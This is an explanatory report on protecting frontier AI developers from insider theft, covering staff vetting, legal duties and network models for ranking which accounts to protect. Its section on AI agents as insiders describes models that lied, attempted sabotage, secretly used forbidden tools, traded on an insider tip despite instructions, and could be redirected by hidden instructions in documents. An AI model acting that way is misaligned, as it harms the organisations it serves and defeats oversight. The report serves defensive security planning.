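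A licence application covers one person and includes their CV, which officials use to assess the risk that the technology will end up elsewhere. The employee can't do the controlled work while the application is pending. Exceptions let nationals of partner countries receive some technology without a licence, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. The rules for military technology are stricter, and the government's policy under them is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security concludes that developers may have to keep some employees away from certain weapons-related tests, while letting them use the models for other work.

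This narrower exclusion fits the risk better than the June order did. But it depends on classifying the work correctly, and a developer can't always know in advance whether a model's answer will contain military information, ordinary controlled technology or neither.

### Nationality, contacts and conduct

Nationality has some advantages as a criterion for vetting. It is easy to establish and fairly hard to hide, and a government can put pressure on its citizens through their relatives at home or its control over their passports. A person's contacts are much harder to check, because someone who intends to steal secrets is unlikely to mention a foreign recruiter on a form.

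But screening by nationality singles out far too many honest people. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Some of them are US citizens, so the share of foreign nationals must be lower, but it is probably still large. Another study found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China.

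Suppose that 2,000 of a developer's 5,000 staff are foreign nationals, and that four of its five malicious employees are among them. A rule against foreign nationals would exclude 1,996 honest people to stop four malicious ones. Suppose also that a review of contacts and conduct would flag three of the five malicious employees and 5% of honest ones, about 250 people. The nationality rule would stop one more malicious employee than the review, but it would exclude almost eight times as many honest people as the review would flag.

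On these invented numbers, a developer that cared only about theft might still choose the nationality rule. It would then lose two-fifths of its staff, many of whom would take algorithmic insights to other employers, some perhaps in China. The Chinese government runs programmes to attract top researchers and has also approached people with no ties to China. The talent argument is therefore partly about security, because a rule that drives researchers away can spread the knowledge it was meant to protect.

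Vetting people on their contacts and conduct is also fairer than vetting them on nationality, because they can explain or end a business tie and report a suspicious approach, but they cannot change where they were born. Employees who expect suspicion because of their nationality may hesitate to tell the security team that someone has threatened their family, and the developer would then lose one of its few chances to learn of coercion early.

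One provision in the US rules on military technology contains a model for such a review. A company may screen employees for "substantive contacts" with certain countries instead of denying them access on nationality alone. These contacts include regular travel to those countries, continuing contact with their officials or citizens, business or financial ties, and other conduct that suggests a risk of diversion.

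A company that applies this test carelessly can turn it into a nationality rule. Almost everyone who grew up in another country still has contact with its citizens, including family. A developer should give little weight to ordinary family contact and more to undisclosed payments, an outside job in the same field or a false answer about travel. Ding's business contacts had changed completely between his hiring by Google and 2022, though his nationality had not.

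Just Security proposes matching the depth of review to a person's access. Most staff would only have their legal status checked and be screened against government lists. Those who query unreleased models or run weapons and cyber tests would also have their contacts reviewed. The few who can move weights or disable a model's safeguards would complete a detailed questionnaire and undergo continuous checks, based on the factors the government considers for security clearances. Like the SL5 Standard, this scheme concentrates the burden on a small group, which makes it cheaper and easier to justify.

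### Background reports and government help

Most frontier developers are headquartered in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act regulates background reports. An employer that obtains such a report from an outside firm must tell the person in writing what the inquiry covers and get their written permission. The person also has the right to request a copy of the report.

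Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told a US Senate committee that these duties can prevent checks for foreign influence. He argued that an employer should not share a counterintelligence assessment with a job candidate. The objection is serious because a foreign agent who read the assessment would learn which contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed.

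The right to a copy also protects honest people, who make up nearly all of those flagged in the example above. An investigator may confuse two people with the same name or mistake a cousin's employer for the candidate's. The candidate is often the only person who can spot the error. If the law allowed secret reports, a developer would reject more honest applicants and might never learn of its mistakes.

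A government could carry out the sensitive part of the check itself. In early June 2026, a week before the order to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to work with willing AI companies. It listed help with personnel vetting as one possible form of support. Under the arrangement Just Security describes, the government would keep the intelligence to itself and give the developer only a recommendation about access.

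The memorandum mentions this help only as a possibility. A developer given a recommendation without reasons also couldn't tell whether it was based on a secret payment or merely on a brother's job. The government could reduce this problem by letting a separate official review disputed cases. Just Security also suggests that Congress override the state rules for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs. This would leave other workers' rights alone if Congress defined those jobs by what people can access and didn't include everyone at an AI company.

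Monitoring after hiring raises similar difficulties. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how feasible it is in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois, and how to screen non-US citizens or staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard.

### Duties in California and the European Union

SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by people inside or outside the company. This duty doesn't extend to algorithmic insights. It also doesn't require background checks, so a developer could meet it with access restrictions and monitoring alone.

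The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is more specific about staff. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories have to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders. The code's security measures include training in recognising insider threats and background checks on employees and contractors who have, or could reasonably get, access to unreleased weights. Signatories may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

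The words "could reasonably get it" extend the checks beyond the people on the permission list. They could cover an administrator who has no right to read the weights but can grant that right to others, so deciding whom to check also involves network position. The code lets each developer decide how deep the check goes, so two signatories could both comply while using very different questionnaires.

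### AI agents as insiders

The EU code also treats theft or sabotage by a model as a kind of insider threat. AI agents increasingly hold accounts like those of staff, and *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, a memo mainly about US government agencies, recommends that organisations manage agents in a similar way to staff. It notes that many official insider-threat programmes define an insider as a person, so an agent that leaks a secret may fall outside them.

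The proposal applies whether or not an agent has intentions. Martin and Mercer define insiders by their betrayal of trust, and extend the definition to AI by replacing "person" with "entity". They also argue that some well-known examples of deceptive AI have simpler explanations. One model traded shares on an insider tip after researchers had told it that managers disapproved of such trades. It may have treated the disapproval as irrelevant to its goal of making money. An organisation would suffer the same loss whether or not the model intended to deceive.

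*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* recommends that organisations test an agent under hostile conditions that resemble its future work, monitor it continuously and block harmful actions, and limit its permissions so that it can do little damage if it gets past the tests and monitoring. The evidence for the danger comes largely from experiments in which models lied, attempted sabotage or secretly tried to use forbidden tools, and according to the memo, models may not behave this way in ordinary use. The incidents in Irregular's tests are closer to real conditions, since one model kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real. However, that model was carrying out an attack its testers had asked for.

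Vetting works differently for an AI agent. A developer can test the same model in a thousand simulated situations before giving it any access, which would be impossible with a job candidate. The developer can also record everything the agent does on its systems. Questions about debts, relatives or nationality don't apply. Exposure to outsiders still matters, because an outsider can hide instructions in a document that the agent reads, much as someone recruiting an insider might deceive an employee.

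The base rate is different too. In the example of 5,000 staff, the five malicious people had separate motives. If a developer runs 5,000 copies of one model, a fault in that model may affect all of them, so the number of harmful agents could be close to zero or close to 5,000. Requiring a second copy to approve the first one's actions would then add little protection, so a human or a different model would be a better second approver.

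The SL5 Standard describes misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat, but its first draft contains no measures specifically for them. Some of its general rules would help, such as keeping experiments that AI models design and run in confined environments with few privileges, outside the systems that hold the most sensitive weights. A developer could go further by giving each agent a sensitivity level based on its access and retesting it whenever the model or its permissions change. Since developers may update a model several times a year, an agent would need rescreening much more often than every 13 months.

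## Network models of whom to protect first

Vetting schemes such as the SL5 draft grade positions mainly by what their holders can access directly. To account for network position as well, a developer needs to measure how far a compromise could spread from each account. The standard measures come from research on epidemics, where health authorities must choose whom to vaccinate when they can't vaccinate everyone. That research consists of mathematics, simulations and records of human contact. None of it comes from AI companies, so a frontier developer can rely on its reasoning more safely than on its numerical results.

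### Degree, betweenness and the spread number

A network consists of nodes and the links between them. For a security team, a node could be a person or an account, and a link could be any contact through which a compromise might spread, such as two colleagues opening each other's files. A node's degree is its number of links. Its betweenness is the number of pairs of other nodes whose shortest connecting route runs through it.

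Degree and betweenness can rank people differently. For example, two teams of five might be connected only by a liaison who deals with one person on each team. If everyone also works with all of their own teammates, the liaison has the lowest degree in the network, 2, while most team members have a degree of 4. But every path between the teams runs through the liaison, who therefore has a betweenness of 25, one for each pair of people on different teams. Most team members have a betweenness of 0. According to the review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), protecting the nodes with the highest betweenness is among the most effective strategies, but it requires knowing the whole network, which people rarely do.

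The spread number, R, is the average number of further compromises that each compromised account causes early in an outbreak. The outbreak can keep growing if R is above 1 and dies out if R is below 1.

R depends on who has the links as well as how many there are. A compromise arrives along a link, and someone with 40 links is ten times as likely to be at the end of a given link as someone with four. That person then has 39 other links to pass it on. Newman (2002), in *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, derived the exact point at which outbreaks begin to grow, and his result gives the following formula:

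R = T × Σk(k − 1) / Σk

Here k is a person's degree, T is the chance that a compromise crosses a link, and Σ sums over everyone in the network.

Suppose that 90 people have four contacts each, ten "hubs" have 40 each, and T is 20%.

| Group | People | Contacts each (k) | Σk | Σk(k − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary staff | 90 | 4 | 360 | 1,080 |
| Hubs | 10 | 40 | 400 | 15,600 |
| Total | 100 | | 760 | 16,680 |

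R is 0.2 × 16,680 / 760, or about 4.4. If everyone had the average of 7.6 contacts, R would be 0.2 × 6.6, or about 1.3, so most of the danger comes from the uneven spread of contacts.

The calculation makes several assumptions:

- People link up at random, so hubs don't seek each other out.
- Each compromised account gets one chance to compromise each of its contacts, and contacts don't change in the meantime.
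- The chance of spread may differ between links, but only at random. An administrator whose links are all unusually powerful would break this assumption.
- The network is large. With only 100 people, random linking would give each pair of hubs about two links to each other, which makes no sense for real colleagues. The 100 people are better understood as percentages of a company with thousands of staff.

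### Three ways to choose

The simplest strategy is to protect people at random. If a protected person can neither be compromised nor pass a compromise on, protecting a share g of the staff multiplies R by 1 − g. To bring R down from 4.39 to 1, the developer has to protect 1 − 1/4.39 of its staff, or 77.2%, which means 78 people in a group of 100.

A developer that knows everyone's degree can protect the hubs first. A compromise can't spread through protected people, so only unprotected people count in the numerator. With eight hubs protected, R is 0.2 × (1,080 + 2 × 1,560) / 760, or about 1.1. With nine, it is about 0.7. Protecting nine hubs therefore lowers R more than protecting 78 people chosen at random.

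Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham (2003), in *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*, proposed a way to find hubs without a map of the network. The defender picks a person at random, asks them to name a random contact, and protects that contact. This favours hubs because they appear on many people's contact lists. In the worked network, hubs account for 400 of the 760 link ends, so a named contact is a hub 53% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. Because some people are named more than once, it takes about 33 namings to protect 23 people, roughly eight of them hubs, according to the paper's equations.

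| Strategy | Chance that the first pick is a hub | People to protect | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 78 | A staff list |
| Named contact | 53% | About 23 | About 33 answers |
| Best connected | 100% | 9 | Everyone's number of contacts |

The advantage of targeting depends on the network. *Immunization of complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, 2002) simulated infections on two artificial networks. In one, the nodes had similar numbers of connections, and protecting about 38% of them stopped the infection whether they were chosen randomly or targeted. In the other, a few nodes had very many connections. Protecting the best-connected 16% stopped the infection, but random protection had to cover nearly every node. On a real map of 6,313 parts of the internet, protecting a random quarter cut the infection by less than half.

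Their model lets a node catch the infection again after recovering, so its thresholds differ slightly from those of the worked network. The lesson for a developer is probably the same. Before it pays for a ranking by degree, it should check whether some accounts have far more links than others. If everyone has about the same number, it might as well choose at random.

The named-contact method usually falls between the other two. *Improving immunization strategies* (Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues, 2007) puts the coverage it needs at about 20–25%, which is consistent with the 23 people in the worked network.

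An attack can still spread when R is below 1. With nine hubs protected, an attacker who takes over one random unprotected account then compromises about 1.5 others on average. That would be a success in a flu epidemic, but at an AI developer one of those accounts could have access to the model weights.

Real controls also fail some of the time. If the developer protects all ten hubs but each control fails a fifth of the time, R is 0.2 × (1,080 + 0.2 × 15,600) / 760, or about 1.1, and the outbreak can still grow. To bring R below 1, the controls would have to work at least 83% of the time. A developer with imperfect controls therefore needs to protect more people than it would with perfect ones, or also use measures that lower T, such as stopping accounts from opening each other's files.

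### From contacts to access

Access often runs one way, unlike flu, which colleagues can pass in either direction. A help-desk worker may be able to reset a researcher's password even though the researcher has no power over the help desk. The links in an access graph are therefore arrows. An arrow from one node to another means that whoever controls the first can try to take over the second, for example by logging in to it, administering it or sending it code.

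Security teams already use software such as BloodHound to draw attack graphs of Active Directory, Microsoft's standard system for managing accounts on Windows networks. In *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (2021), the nodes are accounts, computers and security groups, and the attacker's goal is the most powerful administrator account. An AI developer's training systems may not run on Windows, but its security team could draw the same kind of graph with the model's weights as the target.

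The invented example below has two accounts where an attacker might start, a recruiter's and a researcher's.

```
Recruiter --> Help desk --> Build admin --> Build system --> Weights server
                                 ^               |                 ^
Researcher ----------------------+               +-> Custodian ----+
```

The build system turns programmers' code into finished software and installs it on other machines. Every route from the recruiter or the researcher to the weights passes through its administrator's account. A ranking by breadth of access or by degree would still put the administrator near the bottom, because this person can't open the weights, has few contacts and manages only one system.

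The next table gives each arrow a reason and an invented chance that an attacker gets across it.

| Arrow | Reason | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter to help desk | Sends it files | 50% |
| Help desk to build administrator | Can reset the password | 40% |
| Researcher to build administrator | Sends code that the administrator runs | 30% |
| Build administrator to build system | Administers it | 90% |
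| Build system to weights server | Installs software on it | 50% |
| Build system to custodian | Updates the custodian's laptop | 80% |
| Custodian to weights server | Can export the weights | 90% |

*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) models an attacker who takes the route with the highest chance of success. Here that route starts with the researcher and goes through the administrator, the build system and the custodian. Its chance of success is 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 19.4%.

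Two-party authorisation removes an arrow, because an arrow exists only where one account is enough. If the build system accepts changes only after a second person has approved them, an attacker who controls the administrator's account can't get any further with it. Requiring a second person to approve the custodian's exports removes a different arrow, but has a much smaller effect.

| Arrow removed | Attacker's best remaining start and finish | Chance |
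|---|---|---|
| None | Starts with the researcher, finishes through the custodian | 19.4% |
| Researcher to build administrator | Starts with the recruiter, finishes through the custodian | 13.0% |
| Custodian to weights server | Starts with the researcher, finishes straight from the build system | 13.5% |
| Build administrator to build system | No route | 0% |

A developer that thinks only about the custodian would choose the third row, putting its strictest rule on the person with the most obvious access and leaving 70% of the risk in place.

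The zero in the last row holds only if an attacker can't take over both approvers. If the help desk can reset both approvers' passwords, and a trick that worked once works again, an attacker has a 13% chance of succeeding by going through the recruiter and the help desk. The developer could prevent this by requiring someone outside the help desk to handle password resets for approvers.

Attackers can try a second route when the first fails. In *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (2025), each attempt to cross a link can succeed, fail or trigger an alarm. A failure closes that link but lets the attacker try others, while an alarm ends the attack. Someone who controls both starting accounts in the example, and can try every link once without triggering an alarm, reaches the weights 34% of the time. The gap between 19% and 34% is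 a reason to combine access restrictions with monitoring, because someone who tries every route makes many more failed attempts that monitoring could detect.

Before an arrow is removed, somebody has to check that no one needs the access, for example by auditing the access logs. *Enhancing Network Resilience through Machine Learning-powered Graph Combinatorial Optimization* (2023) therefore lets the defender block only a limited number of arrows. Choosing the best ones is a hard calculation, but Guo and colleagues managed it for artificial graphs with tens of thousands of nodes. A developer would probably have more trouble with the chances on the arrows, which it would mostly have to guess.

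### Attackers who choose

Attackers can seek out valuable victims and find out who is protected, which a virus can't do. In the worked network, the custodian of the weights could be one of the 90 people with four contacts. Protecting nine hubs would then bring R below 1 but leave the custodian unprotected, and an attacker who phones the custodian directly doesn't need the compromise to spread. The access graph models this better because it includes a target, whereas R counts every compromised account as an equal loss.

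Attackers also move when defences change. *Attack and interception in networks* (Bloch, Chatterjee and Dutta, 2023) cites research on drug smuggling in Mexico, where traffickers moved their routes away from some towns after voters elected mayors who were tough on crime. The access graph gives a similar result. Removing the researcher's arrow closes the attacker's best route, but the total risk falls by only a third because the attacker switches to the recruiter.

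Economists study this behaviour with games in which defenders choose their protection and an attacker chooses where to strike. If each node pays for its own protection and attacks hit at random, it protects itself too little because it ignores the benefit to its neighbours, as de Witte, Frasca and colleagues (2019) showed for contacts who share sensitive information. But Acemoglu, Malekian and Ozdaglar (2013), in *Network Security and Contagion*, found that a deliberate attacker gives each node an extra reason to invest, since its protection pushes the attack towards somebody else. Teams at a developer could waste money this way if each had its own security budget and tried only to be a harder target than the next team.

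The build administrator has the opposite problem. In the game of Bloch and colleagues, the attacker picks a target and a path to it, and every node on the path has a chance to stop the attack. Each node cares only about attacks aimed at itself, so nodes that are never the target choose no protection, even if they lie on the way to something valuable. Kaźmierowski and Dziubiński (2023), in *Computation of Nash Equilibria of Attack and Defense Games on Networks*, call such nodes "linkers". An administrator with nothing worth stealing may well see strict login rules as a pointless nuisance, and a supplier in that position has a financial reason to skip them.

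A developer can correct this because it decides for the whole network. In the main version of the game, stopping attacks with probability x costs x²/2, so each increase in protection at one place costs more than the last. Stopping half of all attacks at the weights server alone costs 0.125. Stopping about 29% at the administrator and 29% of the remaining attacks at the server also stops half, but costs 0.086, about a third less. For nodes in a line, Bloch and colleagues found that the attacker does worse against a single coordinated defender than against nodes that defend themselves separately.

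Dziubiński and Goyal (2017), in *How do you defend a network?*, showed that the key nodes to defend lie in separators, sets of nodes whose loss splits the network into more pieces. In the access graph, the build administrator alone forms a separator. The key nodes typically differ from those that rank highest on standard centrality measures, such as degree and betweenness.

The right choice also depends on how much an attack costs. Dziubiński and Goyal give an example of a network with one central node and three others, in which defending a node costs 3.5 units. The best plan is to protect all four nodes if an attack costs less than 1 unit, none if it costs between 1 and 5, only the centre if it costs between 5 and 13, and none if it costs more than 13. When an attack costs between 1 and 5 units, protecting the centre alone is a waste because the attacker would still destroy the nodes around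 it.

Their model fits sabotage better than theft. In it, an attack removes a node, and the defender tries to keep the rest of the network connected. A developer trying to stop a theft would often prefer the network to be split, with the weights on one side and the attacker on the other. The model also assumes that a protected node is completely safe, which no login rule can guarantee.

A developer can sometimes redesign the network. Goyal and Vigier (2014), in *Attack, Defence, and Contagion in Networks*, found that the best design is often a star, in which everything connects through one centre that gets all the protection. For the weights, the centre could be a single gateway that every user and program has to go through. Anthropic's plan for researchers to use tools without direct access to the weights moves towards this design. However, everyone's work stops when the gateway fails, and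 a flaw in it exposes everything behind it.

These models suggest measuring an account's network position by how much the attacker's best chance of success falls when the developer protects that account, which is more useful than measuring degree or betweenness. For example, the developer could calculate how much the attacker's best chance falls if a control halves the chance of taking over one account in the access graph.

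| Account with the control | Attacker's best chance afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Build administrator | 9.7% | 9.7 points |
| Custodian | 13.5% | 5.9 points |
| Help desk | 19.4% | None |

The reduction, multiplied by the number of serious attempts a year, replaces p0 − p1 in the formula for a control's value. With one attempt every ten years, a harm of 1,000 and a cost of 1, the control is worth 9.7 when applied to the administrator and 5.9 when applied to the custodian. These figures cover only outsiders who have to work their way in. A custodian who decides to steal the weights is already at the last arrow, so controls against malicious insiders should still start with the custodian.

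A control at the help desk shows no benefit in the table because an attacker has a better route that avoids it. If the developer later removes the researcher's arrow, the only remaining route goes through the help desk, and the same control there cuts the chance from 13% to 6.5%. The developer should therefore recalculate the ranking after every major fix, even if nobody has changed jobs.

### Paying for the map

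Holme and Litvak (2016), in *Cost-efficient vaccination protocols for network epidemiology*, added the cost of gathering information to the comparison. They subtracted the cost of vaccinating people and asking about their contacts from the savings on prevented infections. They tested seven strategies on eight real contact networks, including one from a conference, one from a hospital and two from schools, and on artificial networks.

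Ranking people by their exact number of contacts was never the best value, because the full map of contacts cost more than it saved. Random protection was never the best value either. When information was expensive, the named-contact method was usually best. When information was cheaper, the best methods were mostly those that find the best-connected people without asking everyone, for example by following a chain of contacts. The exception was the largest real network, with 16,730 people, where another method that needs the full map did best.

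The worked network shows how the cost of information affects the choice. Each control costs 1 unit, and each inquiry involves asking one person about their contacts. The full map takes 100 inquiries, and the named-contact method takes about 33.

| Cost of one inquiry | Total cost, best connected | Total cost, named contact | Total cost, random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 14 | 25 | 78 |
| 0.5 | 59 | 40 | 78 |
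| 2 | 209 | 89 | 78 |

The full map is cheaper than named contacts if an inquiry costs less than about a fifth as much as a control. The full map does better here than in the tests by Holme and Litvak, partly because the table leaves out the chain-of-contacts methods.

A developer is probably close to the first row for access between accounts. Its systems already hold permission lists and login records, which software can turn into a graph, and some ordinary companies have measured theirs. The main work for staff is checking the result. Information about who talks to whom is much harder to collect, since the developer would have to question employees or read their messages, and many would object.

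The named-contact method suits that kind of information better. A security team could ask a random sample of staff whom they would turn to if they were locked out of a system or needed an urgent exception to a rule. Cohen and colleagues expect people to give less distorted answers when they name their contacts than when they estimate their own importance. That may hold for honest staff, but an insider could keep an accomplice from being selected by naming someone else. Cohen and colleagues also suggest protecting a few people at random and leaving out a few of those named, so that nobody can be sure how an answer will affect who is protected.

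An access graph can be wrong, and a single missing arrow can matter more than all the recorded ones. Suppose the researcher in the graph still has a forgotten login to the weights server, and it would work for an attacker half the time. The attacker's best chance is then 50%, and two-party authorisation at the build system doesn't lower it. A developer can look for such gaps by asking specialists who simulate attacks to find a route that isn't on the graph.

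## Contact records and how long a ranking stays valid

Links between people or accounts change over time, so a developer that ranks staff on last quarter's records may protect the wrong people next quarter. Network models usually treat these links as fixed. Researchers have studied this problem by replaying records of human contacts, such as emails and conversations, and simulating outbreaks on them. None of these records comes from an AI company, and the simulations don't model how attackers choose victims. A developer can therefore learn more from this work about how quickly contacts change than about how well a control would stop a thief.

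The order of contacts affects where a compromise can spread. If a researcher sends a file to an engineer on Monday and the engineer sends one to a custodian of the weights on Tuesday, a compromise can travel from the researcher to the custodian but not back. A map that combines the whole week's contacts would show both directions as possible. However, Holme and Saramäki (2011), in *Temporal Networks*, point out that timing matters little when something spreads much faster than the network changes. An intruder who moves through a company's accounts in one afternoon faces that day's permissions, so a current map is more useful against such an attack than a history of contacts.

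### Recent contacts and frequent contacts

The named-contact method protects people whom randomly chosen colleagues name. Lee, Rocha and colleagues (2012), in *Exploiting Temporal Network Structures of Human Interaction to Effectively Immunize Populations*, tested two refinements of it. One protects each chosen person's most recent contact, and the other protects their most frequent contact. They tried both on four records:

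| Record | People | Length in days | Contacts | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails between accounts | 3,188 | 83 | 309,125 | Most frequent |
| Messages on a dating site | 29,341 | 512 | 536,276 | Most recent |
| Meetings between escorts and clients in Brazil | 16,730 | 2,232 | 50,632 | Most recent |
| Patients on the same hospital ward in the Stockholm region | 295,107 | 8,521 | 64,625,283 | Most recent |

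The people to protect were chosen using the first three-quarters of the contacts in each record, and the outbreak was simulated on the last quarter. This is a fairer test than using the same contacts for both, because a real defender can't see future contacts.

In the worst case, where every contact passes on the infection, protecting recent contacts reduced outbreaks in the escort data by up to about 20% more than the ordinary named-contact method did. In the email data, protecting frequent contacts beat the ordinary method by about 20%, while protecting recent contacts did worse than the ordinary method. Lee and colleagues also simulated a milder infection that spread in a quarter of contacts and lasted three weeks. Protecting recent contacts then beat the ordinary method by about 15% in the hospital and dating data, and protecting frequent contacts beat it by more than 30% in the email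 data.

The likely reason is a difference in how long ties lasted. In a preprint with the same title, Lee, Rocha and colleagues (2010) found that 48% of the email users appeared in both the first and the last 5% of the record's contacts, compared with 1% or less of the people in each of the other records. When ties last, counting contacts over several months identifies the people someone deals with regularly, whereas the latest message may have gone to a rare correspondent. But the same count identifies people who have already left if ties are short.

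To check this explanation, Lee and colleagues built artificial networks of 1,000 people linked at random, so that only the timing of contacts could matter. Protecting recent contacts worked best when each tie was active for 250 of 10,000 time steps, while protecting frequent contacts worked best when ties didn't end but differed in how often they were used. The better method beat the ordinary one by 10–40%.

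The explanation is convincing, but the difference between email and other contacts looks larger than it is because the records differ in length. The email record covers less than three months and the hospital record more than 23 years, so you would expect few patients to appear at both ends of the hospital record. Lee and colleagues got similar results after cutting the records in half, but half the hospital record is still over 11 years. A developer should compare how long its own ties last with the length of its record, rather than assume that email ties last and other ties don't.

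### How long to observe

*Immunization strategies for epidemic processes in time-varying contact networks* (Starnini, Machens and colleagues, 2013) examines how much observation a ranking needs. It uses records from three conferences and a geriatric ward, each covering 84 to 416 people. Participants wore badges that detected face-to-face contact every 20 seconds.

Longer observation improved the choice of whom to protect, but the benefit soon levelled off. Observing more than about 20% of the record brought little further improvement when the researchers protected 5% of people, and this threshold rose to about 40% when they protected 20%. The people who ended up with the most contacts had usually stood out early, while the ranking further down took longer to settle.

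These percentages don't transfer to a company. A fifth of a conference record was only four to six hours, which is too short to map a developer's working relationships. Starnini and colleagues also warn that early rankings may look stable only because people who arrive first have more time to gather contacts. But a short list of the most connected people still needs less data than a long one.

More data also stopped helping partly because people's importance changed. Someone with many contacts in one period could have few in the next. Starnini and colleagues removed these changes by shuffling the times of all the contacts at random, and protection then worked better than on the real records.

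Unlike Lee and colleagues, Starnini and colleagues found that protecting recent or frequent contacts did no better than the ordinary named-contact method. All three methods did worse than ranking everyone by number of contacts or by betweenness. Starnini and colleagues suggest that the disagreement may be due to the different records or to the starting times, since Lee and colleagues began every outbreak at the moment of protection. A developer therefore has no general rule for choosing between recent and frequent contacts, but it can run the same kind of test on its own data by ranking people on the older records and checking the ranking against the newer ones.

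### People who link departments

The record closest to a developer's situation comes from an office building of the French public health surveillance institute. Génois, Vestergaard and colleagues (2014), in *Data on face-to-face contacts in an office building*, gave 100 of the 145 staff there badges that recorded their face-to-face contacts for two weeks. Most people dealt mainly with their own department, and the average participant met only about 15 of the others.

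Génois and colleagues sorted staff by the share of their contacts who worked in other departments. That share was low for "residents", about half for "linkers" and high for "wanderers". Linkers had the highest betweenness, while wanderers, who included the logistics staff, had low betweenness. Someone who knows people all over the building is not necessarily on the shortest route between two departments.

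Protecting the best linkers worked much better than protecting people at random. With 20% of staff protected, it worked almost as well as choosing those with the highest betweenness. With 5% protected, large outbreaks were nearly as likely but smaller. In *Dynamics and Control of Diseases in Networks with Community Structure*, Salathé and Jones (2010) similarly found, using real and simulated networks, that protecting people who bridge communities works better than protecting those with the most contacts in networks with strong communities.

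Génois and colleagues also chose linkers from one week's data and tested the choice on the other week. Protecting these linkers worked less well than protecting linkers chosen from both weeks, but far better than protecting people at random. Most linkers had between 40% and 60% of their contacts outside their department in each week, although two looked like residents in one of the weeks.

Contact patterns between departments were much steadier from day to day than those between individuals. On a scale where 1 means two days were identical, contact time between departments had an average similarity of 0.75 to 0.87, depending on the day, compared with only 0.10 to 0.32 for pairs of individuals. The similarity for individuals was still well above chance, because it fell below 0.05 when the researchers rewired people's contacts at random while keeping the pattern between departments.

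Génois and colleagues suggest that an employer could find linkers from the organisation chart or a survey, without tracking anyone. This method would be cheap, but they couldn't test it because the anonymised data gave only each person's department. A developer could start by listing people whose jobs require working with several teams, such as programme managers and staff who run shared computing clusters, and then ask the teams whether the list is right.

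Newer evidence suggests caution about ranking individuals. *Temporal contact patterns and the implications for predicting superspreaders* (Pung, Firth and colleagues, 2024) analysed 11 contact networks, including one from the same French building. It divided each record into short intervals and identified the people who together accounted for the top 80% of contacts in each. In workplaces, fewer than 5% of people were in this group at least half the time. This is a strict test, because the workplace intervals lasted only a few minutes and even a very sociable employee spends most of the day at a desk, but the trend was the same over whole days. Pung and colleagues conclude that health authorities have to target more people than models of fixed networks suggest, or target whole groups. This gives AI developers a reason to apply some controls to a team or role instead of trying to identify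 its most connected member.

### Whether central people stay central

Email records cover many more people and longer periods. *From Centrality to Temporary Fame* (Braha and Bar-Yam, 2006) studied 57,158 email users at a large university over 113 days. For each day, it listed the 1,000 people who had exchanged emails with the most others. Two daily lists shared 27% of their names on average, or 33% if both days were working days. People near the top for the whole period were often unremarkable on a particular day.

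These lists overlapped far more than chance would predict, since two random samples of 1,000 users would share only about 17 names. But the users exchanged only about 4,000 messages a day in total, so one or two emails could probably put someone on the list or take them off it. Lists covering longer periods were more alike, but the similarity grew only gradually, and Braha and Bar-Yam found no length of time at which the lists became stable.

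*Empirical Analysis of an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2006) uses much fuller data, with 14.6 million messages between 43,553 people at another large university over 355 days. It counts two people as linked if each had written to the other in the past 60 days. The average number of links stayed fairly steady outside holidays and the ends of semesters, but individuals' ranks changed substantially. Sparse data therefore probably doesn't explain all the instability Braha and Bar-Yam found.

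Kossinets and Watts also found that ties linking separate circles of acquaintances did not keep linking them indefinitely, although the paper doesn't show the data behind this. The linkers in the French office seem more stable, but Génois and colleagues followed people for two weeks, while Kossinets and Watts followed ties for a year. A programme manager could keep linking two departments even if her contacts in each changed every few months.

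A company's network might be steadier than a university's, where many members are students who change classes every semester. Kossinets and Watts call for comparisons with corporate and military networks for this reason. Godoy-Lorite, Guimerà and Sales-Pardo (2016), in *Long-Term Evolution of Email Networks*, followed an organisation with over 1,000 people for four years. They too found that changes in individual ties were highly unpredictable, while the network as a whole followed regular statistical patterns. An AI developer could probably forecast how many well-connected people it will have next year more reliably than who they will be.

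### Measuring stability

Urooj and Gillani (2026), in *Centrality Measures in Temporal Networks*, found limited agreement on how the many measures of importance in changing networks compare. A developer can still measure the stability of whatever ranking it uses by comparing its lists from two dates:

overlap = names on both lists / names on either list

Two lists of 20 people that share 12 names contain 28 different people, so their overlap is 12/28, or 43%. Braha and Bar-Yam instead divided the shared names by the length of one list, which here would give 12/20, or 60%. Anyone who compares stability figures from different studies has to check which formula each study uses.

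A developer can also estimate how quickly a list goes out of date. If a share m of the names drops off each month and nobody returns, the share of original names left after t months is (1 − m)^t. At 10% a month, about 53% remain after six months and 28% after a year.

| Names replaced each month | Original names left after six months | Time until a fifth have gone |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 11 months |
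| 10% | 53% | 2.1 months |
| 25% | 18% | 3 to 4 weeks |

The formula assumes that everyone on the list is equally likely to drop off. Real lists probably mix permanent roles with temporary ones. If ten of the 20 names never change and the other ten change at 20% a month, the list loses 10% of its names in the first month, as in the middle row, but after six months it still has 12.6 of them on average, or 63%. A developer that measured only one month would overestimate how quickly its list changes, so it should also compare lists several months apart.

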